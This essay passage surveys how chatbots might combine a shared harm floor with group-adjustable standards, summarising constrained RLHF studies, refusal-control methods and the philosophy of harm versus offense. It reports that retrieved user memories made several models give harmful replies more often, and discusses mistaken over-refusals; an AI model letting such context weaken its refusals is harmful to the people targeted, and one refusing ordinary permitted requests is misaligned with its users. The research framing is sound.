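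Strictness about hateful content can have a similar drawback. OpenAI allows a model to quote propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, if it labels the quotation and explains why such language is harmful. A community might find even that too upsetting and block it. Its members would then find it harder to learn to recognize propaganda, including propaganda against other people.

A floor can guard against this by guaranteeing some information as well as forbidding some replies. If $M(x)$ is the set of replies that must remain available to everyone, the rule becomes:

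$$M(x) \subseteq A_g(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

A group can then tighten its standard as long as it still allows every reply in $M(x)$. For a question about a drug overdose, $M(x)$ might contain replies that explain how to get emergency help, but a group could still block jokes about drugs. OpenAI makes a similar commitment that people using its consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Nearly everyone would include overdose advice, but deciding what else to include is harder. For example, the communities that object most to information about sexuality are also the ones where guaranteeing access to it would matter most.

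A chatbot can avoid misleading its users even where a group may have it leave something out. Kazeev and Phan discuss laws that require omissions, such as the European "right to be forgotten", which can oblige search engines to remove links about a person. They think AI developers should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows. They treat requirements to state a falsehood differently, and think a model should decline to discuss the subject if it can. The same distinction would be useful for group standards. A chatbot could tell the teenager that a community setting prevents it from discussing same-sex relationships, but it should not tell him that his feelings are an illness.

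Disclosure helps most if the user can then change the setting. Under Facebook's plan, the regional majority chose only a default, which each person could replace at any time. A chatbot could likewise make a community's stricter standard a default and let each member return to the shared one. That wouldn't work for protections meant for children, since a child could switch them off. The guaranteed information in $M(x)$ matters more for children because they can't opt out of the stricter standard.

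## Can training hold a fixed limit while the rest varies?

Training can make violations of a fixed limit rare while other standards vary, but the methods researchers have tested usually still allow some. Many limit the average harm across all replies, which can hide frequent harm to one small group. They also rely on a model to measure harm, and that model can be wrong.

### A limit or a price

A company that has chosen its floor still has to get its chatbot to respect it. One approach is to give each reply two scores. The first is the group's reward, $r_g$, which differs between groups. The second is a cost, $c$, which measures harm to other people and is the same whoever is asking. Training then looks for the behavior $\pi$ that earns the most reward while every reply stays at or below a limit $d$:

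$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, y) \le d \;\text{ for every reply}$$

This is a hard constraint. If a reply's cost is above the limit, the model may not write it, however much the group would like it. A penalty instead subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate $\lambda$, so a large enough reward can outweigh it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)\big]$$

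Suppose people in three communities ask a chatbot for a joke to tell at dinner, and it can choose from three replies. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Enjoyment | Offense | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: a joke full of swearing that puts nobody down | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Q: the joke about the stingy neighbors | 9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| R: a clean joke | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each community's reward is enjoyment minus $w$ times offense. The first community doesn't mind offense ($w = 0$), the second minds it a little ($w = 0.5$), and the third minds it a lot ($w = 2$).

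| Community | Rewards for P, Q, R | No protection | Penalty of 3.5 × cost | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 6, 9, 4 | Q | Q | P |
| $w = 0.5$ | 4.5, 7, 4 | Q | P | P |
| $w = 2$ | 0, 1, 4 | R | R | R |

The penalty takes 2.8 points off Q's score. P then wins in the second community, 4.5 to 4.2, but Q still wins in the first, 6.2 to 6. The limit rules out Q in every community and still lets communities differ on swearing.

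A penalty of more than 3.75 times the cost would also stop Q in the first community. But if that community's enjoyment of Q were 12 instead of 9, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5 times the cost. So the more a community enjoys jokes about its neighbors, the less a fixed penalty rate protects those neighbors.

A very large penalty can have the same effect as a limit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proves that all users will prefer safe to unsafe behavior if the penalty for an unsafe act is more than twice the number of steps times the largest personal reward for a single step. Here there is one step and the largest reward is 9, so any flat penalty above 18 is certain to stop Q. But the developer has to know the largest possible reward, which is difficult if new groups keep arriving with their own reward models.

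A limit has a different weakness in that it depends on an accurate cost score. If the developer takes the cost from lenient raters who put Q at 0.15, Q passes and the first two communities receive it. Pooling the ratings may not help. If the neighbors are 5% of the raters and put Q's cost at 0.8, while everyone else puts it at 0.15, the average is about 0.18, which is still under the limit. A fixed limit protects the neighbors only if the score reflects how the joke affects them.

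A limit also ignores any cost below it. A reply with a cost of 0.19 counts as no worse than one with a cost of 0. A developer who cares about the difference can combine a limit for serious harm with a penalty for the rest.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual procedure for training on people's ratings. The Peking University team asked raters to check each reply against 14 categories of harm and call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The raters then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

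Raters seem to have found it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall ranking.

The safety labels also set the zero point of the cost score, which comparisons alone can't do. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model to give positive scores to replies raters had labeled unsafe and negative scores to those labeled safe, so zero marks the boundary between them. Zero can serve as a shared floor only if all groups use the same cost model, because otherwise it would mark a different boundary for each group.

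The researchers wanted to keep every reply at or below the limit, but this is hard to guarantee for every reply a model might write. They limited the average cost instead, a relaxation that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) finds in many earlier methods. To enforce the average, they used a penalty with a changing rate:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y) - \lambda\,(c(x, y) - d)\big]$$

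Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. In the joke example, $\lambda$ would settle at 3.75 for the first community and 3.125 for the second, and it would fall to 0 for the third, which never wanted Q. Unlike a single fixed penalty, $\lambda$ can rise as far as each community's tastes require while all three communities face the same limit.

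Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed rates between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high rates improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Rates of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the changing rate. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies from a small model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Between rounds, the team also collected new ratings and added prompts that had provoked bad replies, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the constraint.

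This experiment supports the idea that training can pursue a reward under a cost limit, but it used one reward for everybody, so it doesn't show what happens when the reward varies by group. Researchers also disagree about how best to enforce the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method with probabilistic guarantees. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

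### What an average can hide

Limiting the average cost changes the result of the joke example. The first community's model can now tell the joke about the neighbors in a quarter of its replies and the swearing joke in the rest. Its average cost is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is at the limit, and its average reward is 6.75, compared with 6 if it never tells the joke about the neighbors. The second community's model would do the same, so even training that works perfectly would produce the joke about the neighbors in a quarter of replies.

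Averages can also hide harm that falls mostly on one group. Suppose 5% of prompts are about the neighbors, and a chatbot breaks the floor in 20% of its replies to those prompts but never in any others. Its overall violation rate is only 1%.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a version of this problem "safety compensation". If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. A very cautious answer about cooking could therefore offset a demeaning joke. In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training on the average did not make it safer.

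Their remedy is to count only costs above zero:

$$\{c(x, y)\}^+ = \max\{c(x, y),\, 0\}$$

The cautious answer now counts as 0 instead of −10, so it can't offset the cost of an unsafe answer. The average cost is zero only if no answer is unsafe. The researchers trained two small models this way and compared them with Safe RLHF. They measured safety with the cost model used in training and, separately, with GPT-4.

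| Model and method | Safe replies, by the cost model | Safe replies, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, new method | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new method | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The new method did better by both measures. The large gap between the columns is concerning because training pushes a model toward whatever the cost model accepts, including its mistakes. But the two judges worked on mostly different prompts, so some of the gap may come from harder questions.

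Even this method doesn't produce a hard constraint. It raises the penalty rate each time it detects an unsafe reply, but Peng and colleagues capped that rate to keep training under control. Once the rate reaches the cap, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty again.

A developer worried about the neighbors could set a separate limit for each targeted group $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{c(x, y)\}^+ \mid x \text{ is about group } k\big] \le d_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

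Constrained reinforcement learning already allows for several cost functions with a limit on each. The practical problem is finding out which prompts belong to which group. The system that Fleisig and colleagues built identified exactly the right targets for only 58% of comments. Small groups also need a lot of testing. If a developer tries 1,000 ordinary prompts and only 50 are about the neighbors, the true violation rate for such prompts could still be almost 6% even if none of those 50 produces a violation.

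### Models that follow written settings

Training a separate model for every group is expensive. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) instead trained one model to follow written safety settings, which an organization can change without retraining the model. In one of their examples, a game developer's settings allow slurs, threats and bloody fights but not severed limbs. In another, the settings of a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions rule out alcoholic drinks.

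The researchers matched each training prompt with several settings, some that allowed the risky content it asked for and some that didn't. They generated replies and scored each one's error as small for risky content the settings allowed, medium for not answering, and large for content the settings forbade. They then trained the model on about 122,000 pairs of replies in which the better reply contained nothing forbidden.

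The researchers tested the model with a control score. A helpful reply adds up to 1 point if it follows the settings and subtracts up to 1 if it breaks them, while a refusal counts as 0. The table compares an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, which received the settings as instructions, with the same model after the special training. The new settings involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training.

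| Model and settings | Control score | Helpful and within settings | Helpful but breaking settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar settings | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Specially trained, familiar settings | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary, new settings | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Specially trained, new settings | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The trained model was much more useful, but it also broke the settings more than twice as often, mostly because it answered more requests. Among helpful replies, the share that broke the settings rose only from about 8% to 9% with familiar settings, and fell slightly with new ones. That small change may reassure the organization using the model, but other people are affected by the number of bad replies, which went up. The control score only penalizes a bad reply, so enough good replies can make up for it.

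The training method made a large difference. When the Llama model only imitated good replies and did not learn from the pairs, 17.2% of its replies were helpful but broke familiar settings. The researchers could give OpenAI's GPT-4o only this first stage of training, and its rate of such replies rose from 0.8% to 13.3%.

The fixed part of this scheme is a review process outside the model. A safety expert at the organization proposes settings, the company that provides the model reviews and edits them, and ordinary users get only the finished version. Zhang and colleagues stress that users should never have direct access to the adjustable model, because somebody could give it unethical settings. If a reviewer approves settings that allow demeaning jokes, the model has been trained to follow them. By contrast, the tiered proposals in the previous section include some rules that hold whatever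 an organization or user asks for.

A developer could try to train in such rules by including settings that nominally allow something such as incitement, while still marking every reply that contains it as wrong. The model might then learn to ignore some permissions, but the study didn't test this.

### Adding refusals to a finished model

A developer can also leave the model's existing safety training alone and let groups add restrictions. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with control tokens, short strings of learned numbers that the system puts in front of a user's message. Each set of tokens switches on refusals for one subject. The researchers trained sets for addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, and froze the model itself, so removing the tokens restores its original behavior exactly.

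Training aimed to make the model refuse requests that fell under an active restriction and answer all others much as it would have without the tokens. The second goal matters because a model can easily learn to refuse everything whenever a restriction is present.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with one to four restrictions active. The first column of figures is the share of restricted requests the model refused, and the second is the share of other requests it refused by mistake.

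| Method | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 44.5–76.7% | 10.2–13.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | 98.3–99.5% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Five control tokens per subject | 99.8–100% | 1.8–4.3% |

Written instructions became less effective as restrictions increased, with correct refusals falling from 76.7% for one restriction to 44.5% for four. The control tokens stayed reliable, but only because the researchers had trained them in combination. When they trained each set separately and then switched on several at once, one set could override the others. Any design that adds a floor and a group's own rules separately runs this risk.

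The design suits the one-way rule from the previous section, because groups can use it only to tighten the shared standard. But the subjects tested, such as betting, are fairly easy to recognize because requests about them mention them directly. Deciding whether a joke demeans the neighbors requires judgment.

The test set was small, with about 100 requests per subject. Ordinary models would answer all of these requests, so the results don't show whether the tokens disturb refusals the model already had, such as refusing to help with an attack. Peng and colleagues also didn't test users trying to get around the restrictions.

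### Learning the limit from people who want different things

All of these methods need someone to specify what is unsafe. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* instead tries to learn what is unsafe from ordinary comparisons, without asking separately about safety. It treats each user's reward as the sum of a personal part and a large shared penalty for anything unsafe.

Training one reward model on everybody's comparisons and adding its output to the reward for a new task doesn't work well. With enough data, the model learns to rank safe behavior above unsafe behavior, but it also learns the personal tastes of whoever supplied the most comparisons. The result depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives the model.

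The proposed method learns a range of behaviors, each suited to one kind of user. It then trains a second model to do a new task by choosing only among those behaviors. If every user avoids unsafe acts, every learned behavior should avoid them too, and so should any combination of those behaviors.

Most of the tests used simulated robots with different goals but the same safety rules. When one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method cut safety violations to 3–4% of the level from pursuing the task alone. Adding the rewards together left them at 45%, averaged over different weights. The language test was tiny, with a single question about pets and two simulated users who preferred to hear about different animals but both rejected replies encouraging cruelty. A model that pursued only the new task picked a harmful reply 24% of the time. The new method never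 did, although its task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

The method depends on users agreeing about what is unsafe, so it can find a limit they share but can't settle a disagreement. Users probably do agree about cruelty to pets, and the method might also recover a rule against urging attacks on the neighbors. But most people in the man's community would choose the joke over a refusal, so a behavior suited to them would include telling it, and the second model could then use that behavior. The method is also sensitive to mistakes in the data. Randomly flipping some of the comparisons made safety worse but hardly changed task performance.

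### When knowing the user weakens refusals

A chatbot needs information about its user to adapt to them, and that information can weaken limits that nobody meant to change. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested chatbots that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. Those conversations were harmless and covered topics like hobbies, work and plans. They sent the chatbots the same harmful requests with and without three retrieved memories, and an automated judge decided whether each reply was harmful.

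| Model | Harmful replies without memories | With memories, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% of its original level. For requests involving hate speech, which are the most relevant to the neighbors, GPT-4o's rate rose from 25.0% to between 38.1% and 41.9%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

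Guo and colleagues think the memories make a harmful request look innocent. A request about starting a fire, for example, seems less suspicious from someone who often goes hiking. Two further results support this. When the researchers added conversations on one theme, such as money trouble, harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to that theme, so the extra text alone can't explain the effect. They also found that memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal activity on harmful requests closer to its activity on harmless ones.

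The study tested personal memories rather than group standards, and none gave the model permission to be less careful. A group standard might have a similar side effect. If a chatbot is told that a user's community enjoys rough humor, it may treat a request to harass somebody as more rough humor. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a developer could by sending the same forbidden requests under each group's settings and comparing the refusal rates.

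A simple reminder reduced harmful replies. Before the chatbot answered, the system picked out memories that might make the request look legitimate and told the model not to use them to justify anything unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini and three of the memory systems, the share of harmful replies fell from 28.5–29.7% to 19.4–24.1%, close to or below the 23.1% without memories. For two of the systems, the reminder hardly affected how well the chatbot used what it knew about the user, but for the third, one measure of this fell by 18.6%.

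### Checking each reply

A developer can also add a separate check after the model writes a reply for the user's group. The shared cost model scores the reply, and the system replaces it with a refusal if the score is above the limit. This applies the limit to every reply instead of to the average score. If the check reads only the request and the reply, the user's group and memories can't influence it directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) intervenes earlier, balancing reward against cost while a frozen model is writing.

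Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version in which their specially trained model checked its own replies against the settings. The share of replies that were helpful but broke the settings fell from 5.2% to 3.0% with familiar settings and from 8.0% to 4.0% with new ones. The check also removed some good replies, and with familiar settings the share that were both helpful and acceptable fell from 52.0% to 45.5%.

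How reliably such a check enforces the limit depends on the accuracy of the cost score. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of replies correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose a check is right 86% of the time for both kinds of reply, and 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful. It would block 43 harmful replies and let 7 through, but it would also block 133 harmless ones. Raising the cutoff would block fewer harmless replies but let more harmful ones through.

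## Is the line between harm and offense itself agreed?

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between harm and offense, and raters disagree about which side many texts fall on. Most people would call help with a stabbing harmful and a swear word in a story offensive at worst, but texts that demean a group without calling for violence are especially hard to place.

The training methods in the previous section can't settle where the line between harm and offense falls, because they enforce whatever cost score the developer assigns to a text such as the joke about the stingy neighbors.

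### Mill and Feinberg

The distinction between harm and offense comes from a debate about criminal law. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, object that theorists have used the name for at least two principles. The test could be, for instance, whether an act is harmful in itself or whether banning it would prevent harm. Telling the joke once may harm nobody, but refusing to tell it to thousands of people could still prevent harm if a few of them would have treated the neighbors worse after hearing it.

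Mill's principle gives no reason to ban acts that upset people without harming them. But in *Offense to others*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1985) defended a separate offense principle, under which preventing shock, disgust or revulsion always counts in favor of a ban, although other considerations can outweigh it.

*Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains that, for Feinberg, harm is a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and people have no interest as such in not being offended. Offense is a family of unpleasant mental states. A passage from Feinberg in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) lists disgust and embarrassment, but also boredom and some kinds of anger and fear. Simpson adds that people can be harmed without knowing it, but can't be offended without feeling offended. A neighbor who is turned away by a landlord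 because of the joke is harmed even if she never hears it. If she overhears it on a train and fumes for an hour, she is certainly offended, but it is less clear that she is harmed.

Feinberg asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. These passengers don't set back the rider's interests, but she can't easily leave or think about anything else. Feinberg compared this to a foul smell or a piercing noise, which the law already restricts as a nuisance. Someone who can't control their attention has lost some freedom, so a society that values freedom has a reason to restrict such behavior.

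Offense is often a weak reason to ban an act. Under Feinberg's tests, as Simpson describes them, the case for a ban is strongest if the act offends many people, is malicious, is hard to avoid and serves no important purpose. It is weakest if the offense is mild, or if the people offended sought out the act or could easily have avoided it.

If the man asks a chatbot for the joke and reads it alone, these tests give almost no reason to stop him, because the only person who sees it wanted to. The reason is much stronger if he reads it aloud in an office where one of the neighbors works, because she can't easily leave. The chatbot writes the same words in both cases and usually has no information about which one applies.

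The tests support letting each user choose how much swearing they see, since the user is normally the one who would be offended, but they don't support letting users choose how much harm a chatbot does to other people. This is the philosophical basis for a shared floor with adjustable thresholds above it, and it works only if people can tell harm from offense.

Some of the neighbors may be upset just to know that people tell such jokes in private. Feinberg thought that anyone who wanted to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses faced a dilemma, because they had to appeal either to the offense principle or to legal moralism, the view that the state may ban an act simply because it is immoral. He rejected legal moralism. But he also thought that nuisance was a poor model for what he called profound offenses, such as mistreating a dead body, which can appall people who only hear about it.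 So even Feinberg's scheme includes a kind of offense much more serious than a nuisance like a bad smell.

*Offensive Conduct* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, goes further and defines offensive conduct as treating people without due consideration or respect, whether or not it distresses them. On this definition, some offensive conduct is also harmful, because it reduces what people have or can do. The dissertation also criticizes judging an offense's seriousness by the majority's reaction. A reward model trained on pooled ratings does something similar, since it would score the joke as harmless if most raters laughed, even if the joke treated the neighbors with contempt.

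### Does protecting people from offense create more of it?

Simpson accepts that being offended can limit someone's freedom. But he argues that laws against offense probably make it more common by encouraging people to take offense, which adds to the problem Feinberg wanted to solve. He distinguishes immediate aversion from a lasting feeling that people dwell on. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals feels much the same initial shock whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have slipped, but she is far more likely to stay troubled by the flasher because of what she takes the act to mean.

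By analogy, a chatbot that refuses the joke and explains that the joke demeans the neighbors may teach its users, including some of the neighbors, to be bothered by jokes they used to ignore. Simpson presents his claim about the law as a conjecture, and extending it to chatbots is even more speculative.

The objection also assumes that the joke is offensive but not harmful. If the joke makes landlords warier of the neighbors, the neighbors are better off noticing it. Simpson's argument therefore can't show whether the joke is harmful or only offensive.

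### Speech that lowers people's standing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech causes harm, not just offense. In a decent society, he wrote, people can go to work, shop and send their children to school with the assurance that others accept them as ordinary members. Posters and leaflets calling a group vermin damage that assurance and show other bigots that they are not alone. On this view, hate speech damages its targets' social standing, whatever they feel. Waldron explicitly opposed using the law to protect people from offense.

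His argument fits the joke only loosely. He was concerned with vicious attacks that stay visible in public, while the joke is mild and the man may read it in private. The argument fits better if many people post such jokes, because the neighbors then live among constant reminders that others look down on them. Each joke would contribute little to this harm, so a rater who sees one reply at a time would find it hard to judge.

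Critics also doubt that the law should protect standing in this way. Simpson quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered freedom to offend the essence of negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Dworkin also argued that a democracy loses some of its right to enforce laws against discrimination if it silences the people who oppose them. That objection has less force against a chatbot's refusal, because a man who can't get the joke from a chatbot can still tell it himself and vote as he likes.

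The philosopher Rae Langton made a different argument in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993). She started from the idea that people can do things by speaking. When a tennis umpire calls a ball out, the call settles the point as well as describing the ball. Similarly, when officials in apartheid South Africa announced that Black people could not vote, the announcement itself subordinated them. Speech of this kind ranks people as inferior, makes discrimination against them seem legitimate and takes away their powers. Langton argued that pornography may do this to women.

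The argument depends on the speaker's authority. A dinner guest who tells a joke doesn't set the neighbors' place in society, just as a spectator who shouts "out" doesn't settle the point. A chatbot arguably has more authority than a dinner guest, because many people treat its answers as neutral and well informed. But a user who asks for a joke probably doesn't take it as a ruling on what the neighbors are like.

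Others who objected to pornography relied more on its effects. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, whose proposals led to an ordinance in Indianapolis, argued that pornography changes attitudes and drives behavior. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, describes two replies. The philosopher Judith Butler held that words do not injure automatically, because people can resist in the gap between the speech and the harm. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who struck down the ordinance, accepted that pornography harmed women but thought this only showed its power as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

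Easterbrook's reply shows that deciding whether a text is harmful may not settle whether to allow it. Someone could agree that the joke harms the neighbors and still think people should be free to tell it.

*SHARD* (2026), a paper on training language models to handle risky requests, builds its guidelines on Mill, Feinberg and Waldron, among others. The guidelines define harm as an identifiable setback to safety, privacy, property or civic standing. Demeaning texts count as harm because the definition includes civic standing, and the guidelines forbid keeping language that degrades a protected group when a request is reworded, even in an academic setting. But they also adopt Mill's rule that only demonstrable harm to others justifies a restriction. These two requirements may conflict over the joke, which seems to degrade the neighbors but has not been shown to set back their interests.

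### When every side claims harm

Mill's followers used the harm principle to rule out laws against acts that harmed nobody else. If an act did harm somebody, the state still had to consider other reasons before banning it. Harcourt argues that by the 1990s the principle ruled out hardly anything, because people were making serious claims of harm about almost every act that others had once condemned as immoral.

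One of his examples is a vote in November 1998, when 14 Chicago neighborhoods chose to close their liquor stores and bars. Campaigners in an earlier period might have called drinking a sin, but the city's mayor talked about home values, children and the quality of life. Both sides of the debate over drugs also came to emphasize harm. Supporters of legalization had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, but they later emphasized the harm done by the war on drugs, while their opponents emphasized the harm done by drugs.

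Once both sides can point to a harm, someone has to compare the harms, and the harm principle doesn't explain how. Harcourt notes that Feinberg excluded minor harms and discussed how to allow for a harm's probability. But Feinberg left the comparison of two serious harms to the legislator's fallible judgment.

The same thing can happen with chatbots. The neighbors can argue that demeaning jokes cost them flats and jobs. People who write in African American English can argue that strict filters harm them by blocking ordinary messages, as the third section described. A comedian can argue that refusals harm his livelihood. All three can appeal to a developer's rule to prevent harm.

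Harcourt's argument is limited, however, because he describes how people argue in public, and a claim of harm can be common without being true. A developer can ask for evidence, such as whether landlords who have read the joke reply to fewer of the neighbors' applications. That would rule out some claims but not all. If the joke reduced replies by 1%, the developer would still have to decide whether that was enough to justify refusing it.

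Defenders of free speech worry that a wide notion of harm would cover much legitimate speech. A harsh review can close a restaurant, and an accurate report of fraud can ruin a banker. A history of a massacre can lower the standing of the descendants of those who committed it. Each of these sets back someone's interests, and a chatbot that refused to help with them would be of little use to critics, journalists or historians.

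Feinberg's definition avoids this problem because it counts only *wrongful* setbacks as harm, and an honest review of a bad meal doesn't wrong the restaurant. But the definition then depends on a judgment about right and wrong. The man's community may agree that the joke makes life slightly harder for the neighbors and still deny that it wrongs them, since everyone teases everyone, and more research on landlords wouldn't settle that disagreement.

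All these theories except Langton's were mainly about what a state may punish, and refusing to write a joke is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence. A developer can therefore act on weaker reasons than a legislature needs, but it has to give those reasons, such as not wanting its product to demean people, instead of presenting the joke as a proven harm.

### Hateful or merely offensive?

Raters face a similar question when they label posts for hate speech. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The line between hateful and offensive isn't exactly the line between harm and offense, but many proposed floors forbid hateful text and allow text that is only offensive.

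In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the posts on which the crowdworkers disagreed, about half of the total. The test set had 950 disputed posts. On 405 of them (42.6%), the crowdworkers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, and none labeled it normal.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary. That is somewhat too strong, because the other 545 disputed posts, which make up the majority, each had at least one "normal" label. The boundary between hateful and offensive is a large source of disagreement, but so is whether a text is objectionable at all.

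Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that the majority called offensive, compared with 50.5% of those it called hateful and 35.5% of those it called normal. The higher rate for offensive posts is partly expected, because "offensive" is the middle category and raters can depart from it in either direction.

The highlighted words help to show whether people were simply careless. For each pair of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the researchers measured the overlap between the words the two had highlighted, $A$ and $B$:

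$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two people's highlights is the number of words they both highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. If two people each highlight four words and have three in common, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label.

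So many raters apparently reacted to the same words but drew the line in different places, as the man and his neighbor would if they both pointed to "stingy" but disagreed about how bad it was. The overlap doesn't rule out carelessness, though, because even someone who has misread the rest of the post can easily spot a slur.

### Can a better model find the line?

Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether different training methods could handle the disagreement. They trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to label the posts. One learned from majority votes and another from the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate head for each of 106 raters, like the multi-head classifiers in the first section, and averaged the heads' predictions.

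| Training | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One head per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The version with one head per rater was best on undisputed posts and worst on disputed ones. On disputed posts that the majority called offensive, it was right only 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the version trained on majority votes. Its one advantage was lower confidence when it was wrong, which a developer could use to send difficult texts to a person.

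The low accuracy on disputed posts is partly a result of how the test is scored. A model is counted as right if it matches the majority, so when three raters split two to one, a model that perfectly imitated a randomly chosen rater would be right only 67% of the time. The test also doesn't show that separate standards for groups would fail, because averaging the heads combines everyone's views into one verdict. Muhumuza and colleagues point this out and suggest trying juries, which they couldn't do because HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds.

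For the same reason, the study can't show whether the disagreement follows cultural lines. With three raters per post, one dissenting label may reflect a different view of hate or a tired rater. The results also come from one dataset and one type of model.

The researchers recommend replacing the three labels with a graded scale, say from 1 to 5, which would let raters express small differences. A shared floor would still need a cutoff. If the man's community rates the joke 2 and the neighbors rate it 4, the developer has to decide whether 3 is too much. Li and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and people still disagreed widely about the same prompts.

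Some developers leave a model to distinguish harm from offense. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) includes a prompt that asks an AI judge to sort replies into types of harm. The prompt defines profanity as language that people find offensive or unacceptable "in a given context", and has a separate category for anything "considered universally harmful". It doesn't define the second category any further, so the judge has to decide what everyone would consider harmful.

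### Separating safety from local manners

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful attempt to separate harm from offense. It tests AI models that accept both text and images. Local teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote the prompts, and the full set has 6,448 in eight languages. People who know the place and the language judge a sample of the models' replies twice, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness.

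In a typical example, a user sends a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a gift. A clock is physically harmless, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending someone's funeral. A reply that encourages the gift is therefore safe but inappropriate, and a single label would wrongly treat it as either dangerous or fine.

The ratings for unsafe and inappropriate replies seem to measure different things. Parrish and colleagues used an automated judge to score three models in 14 combinations of place and language. In all 42 cases, the model scored higher for inappropriate replies than for unsafe ones. One model had no unsafe replies to English prompts from Pakistan, but a score of 0.41 for inappropriate ones. These scores are preliminary, because the judge missed 61–68% of the violations that people found in the models with few violations.

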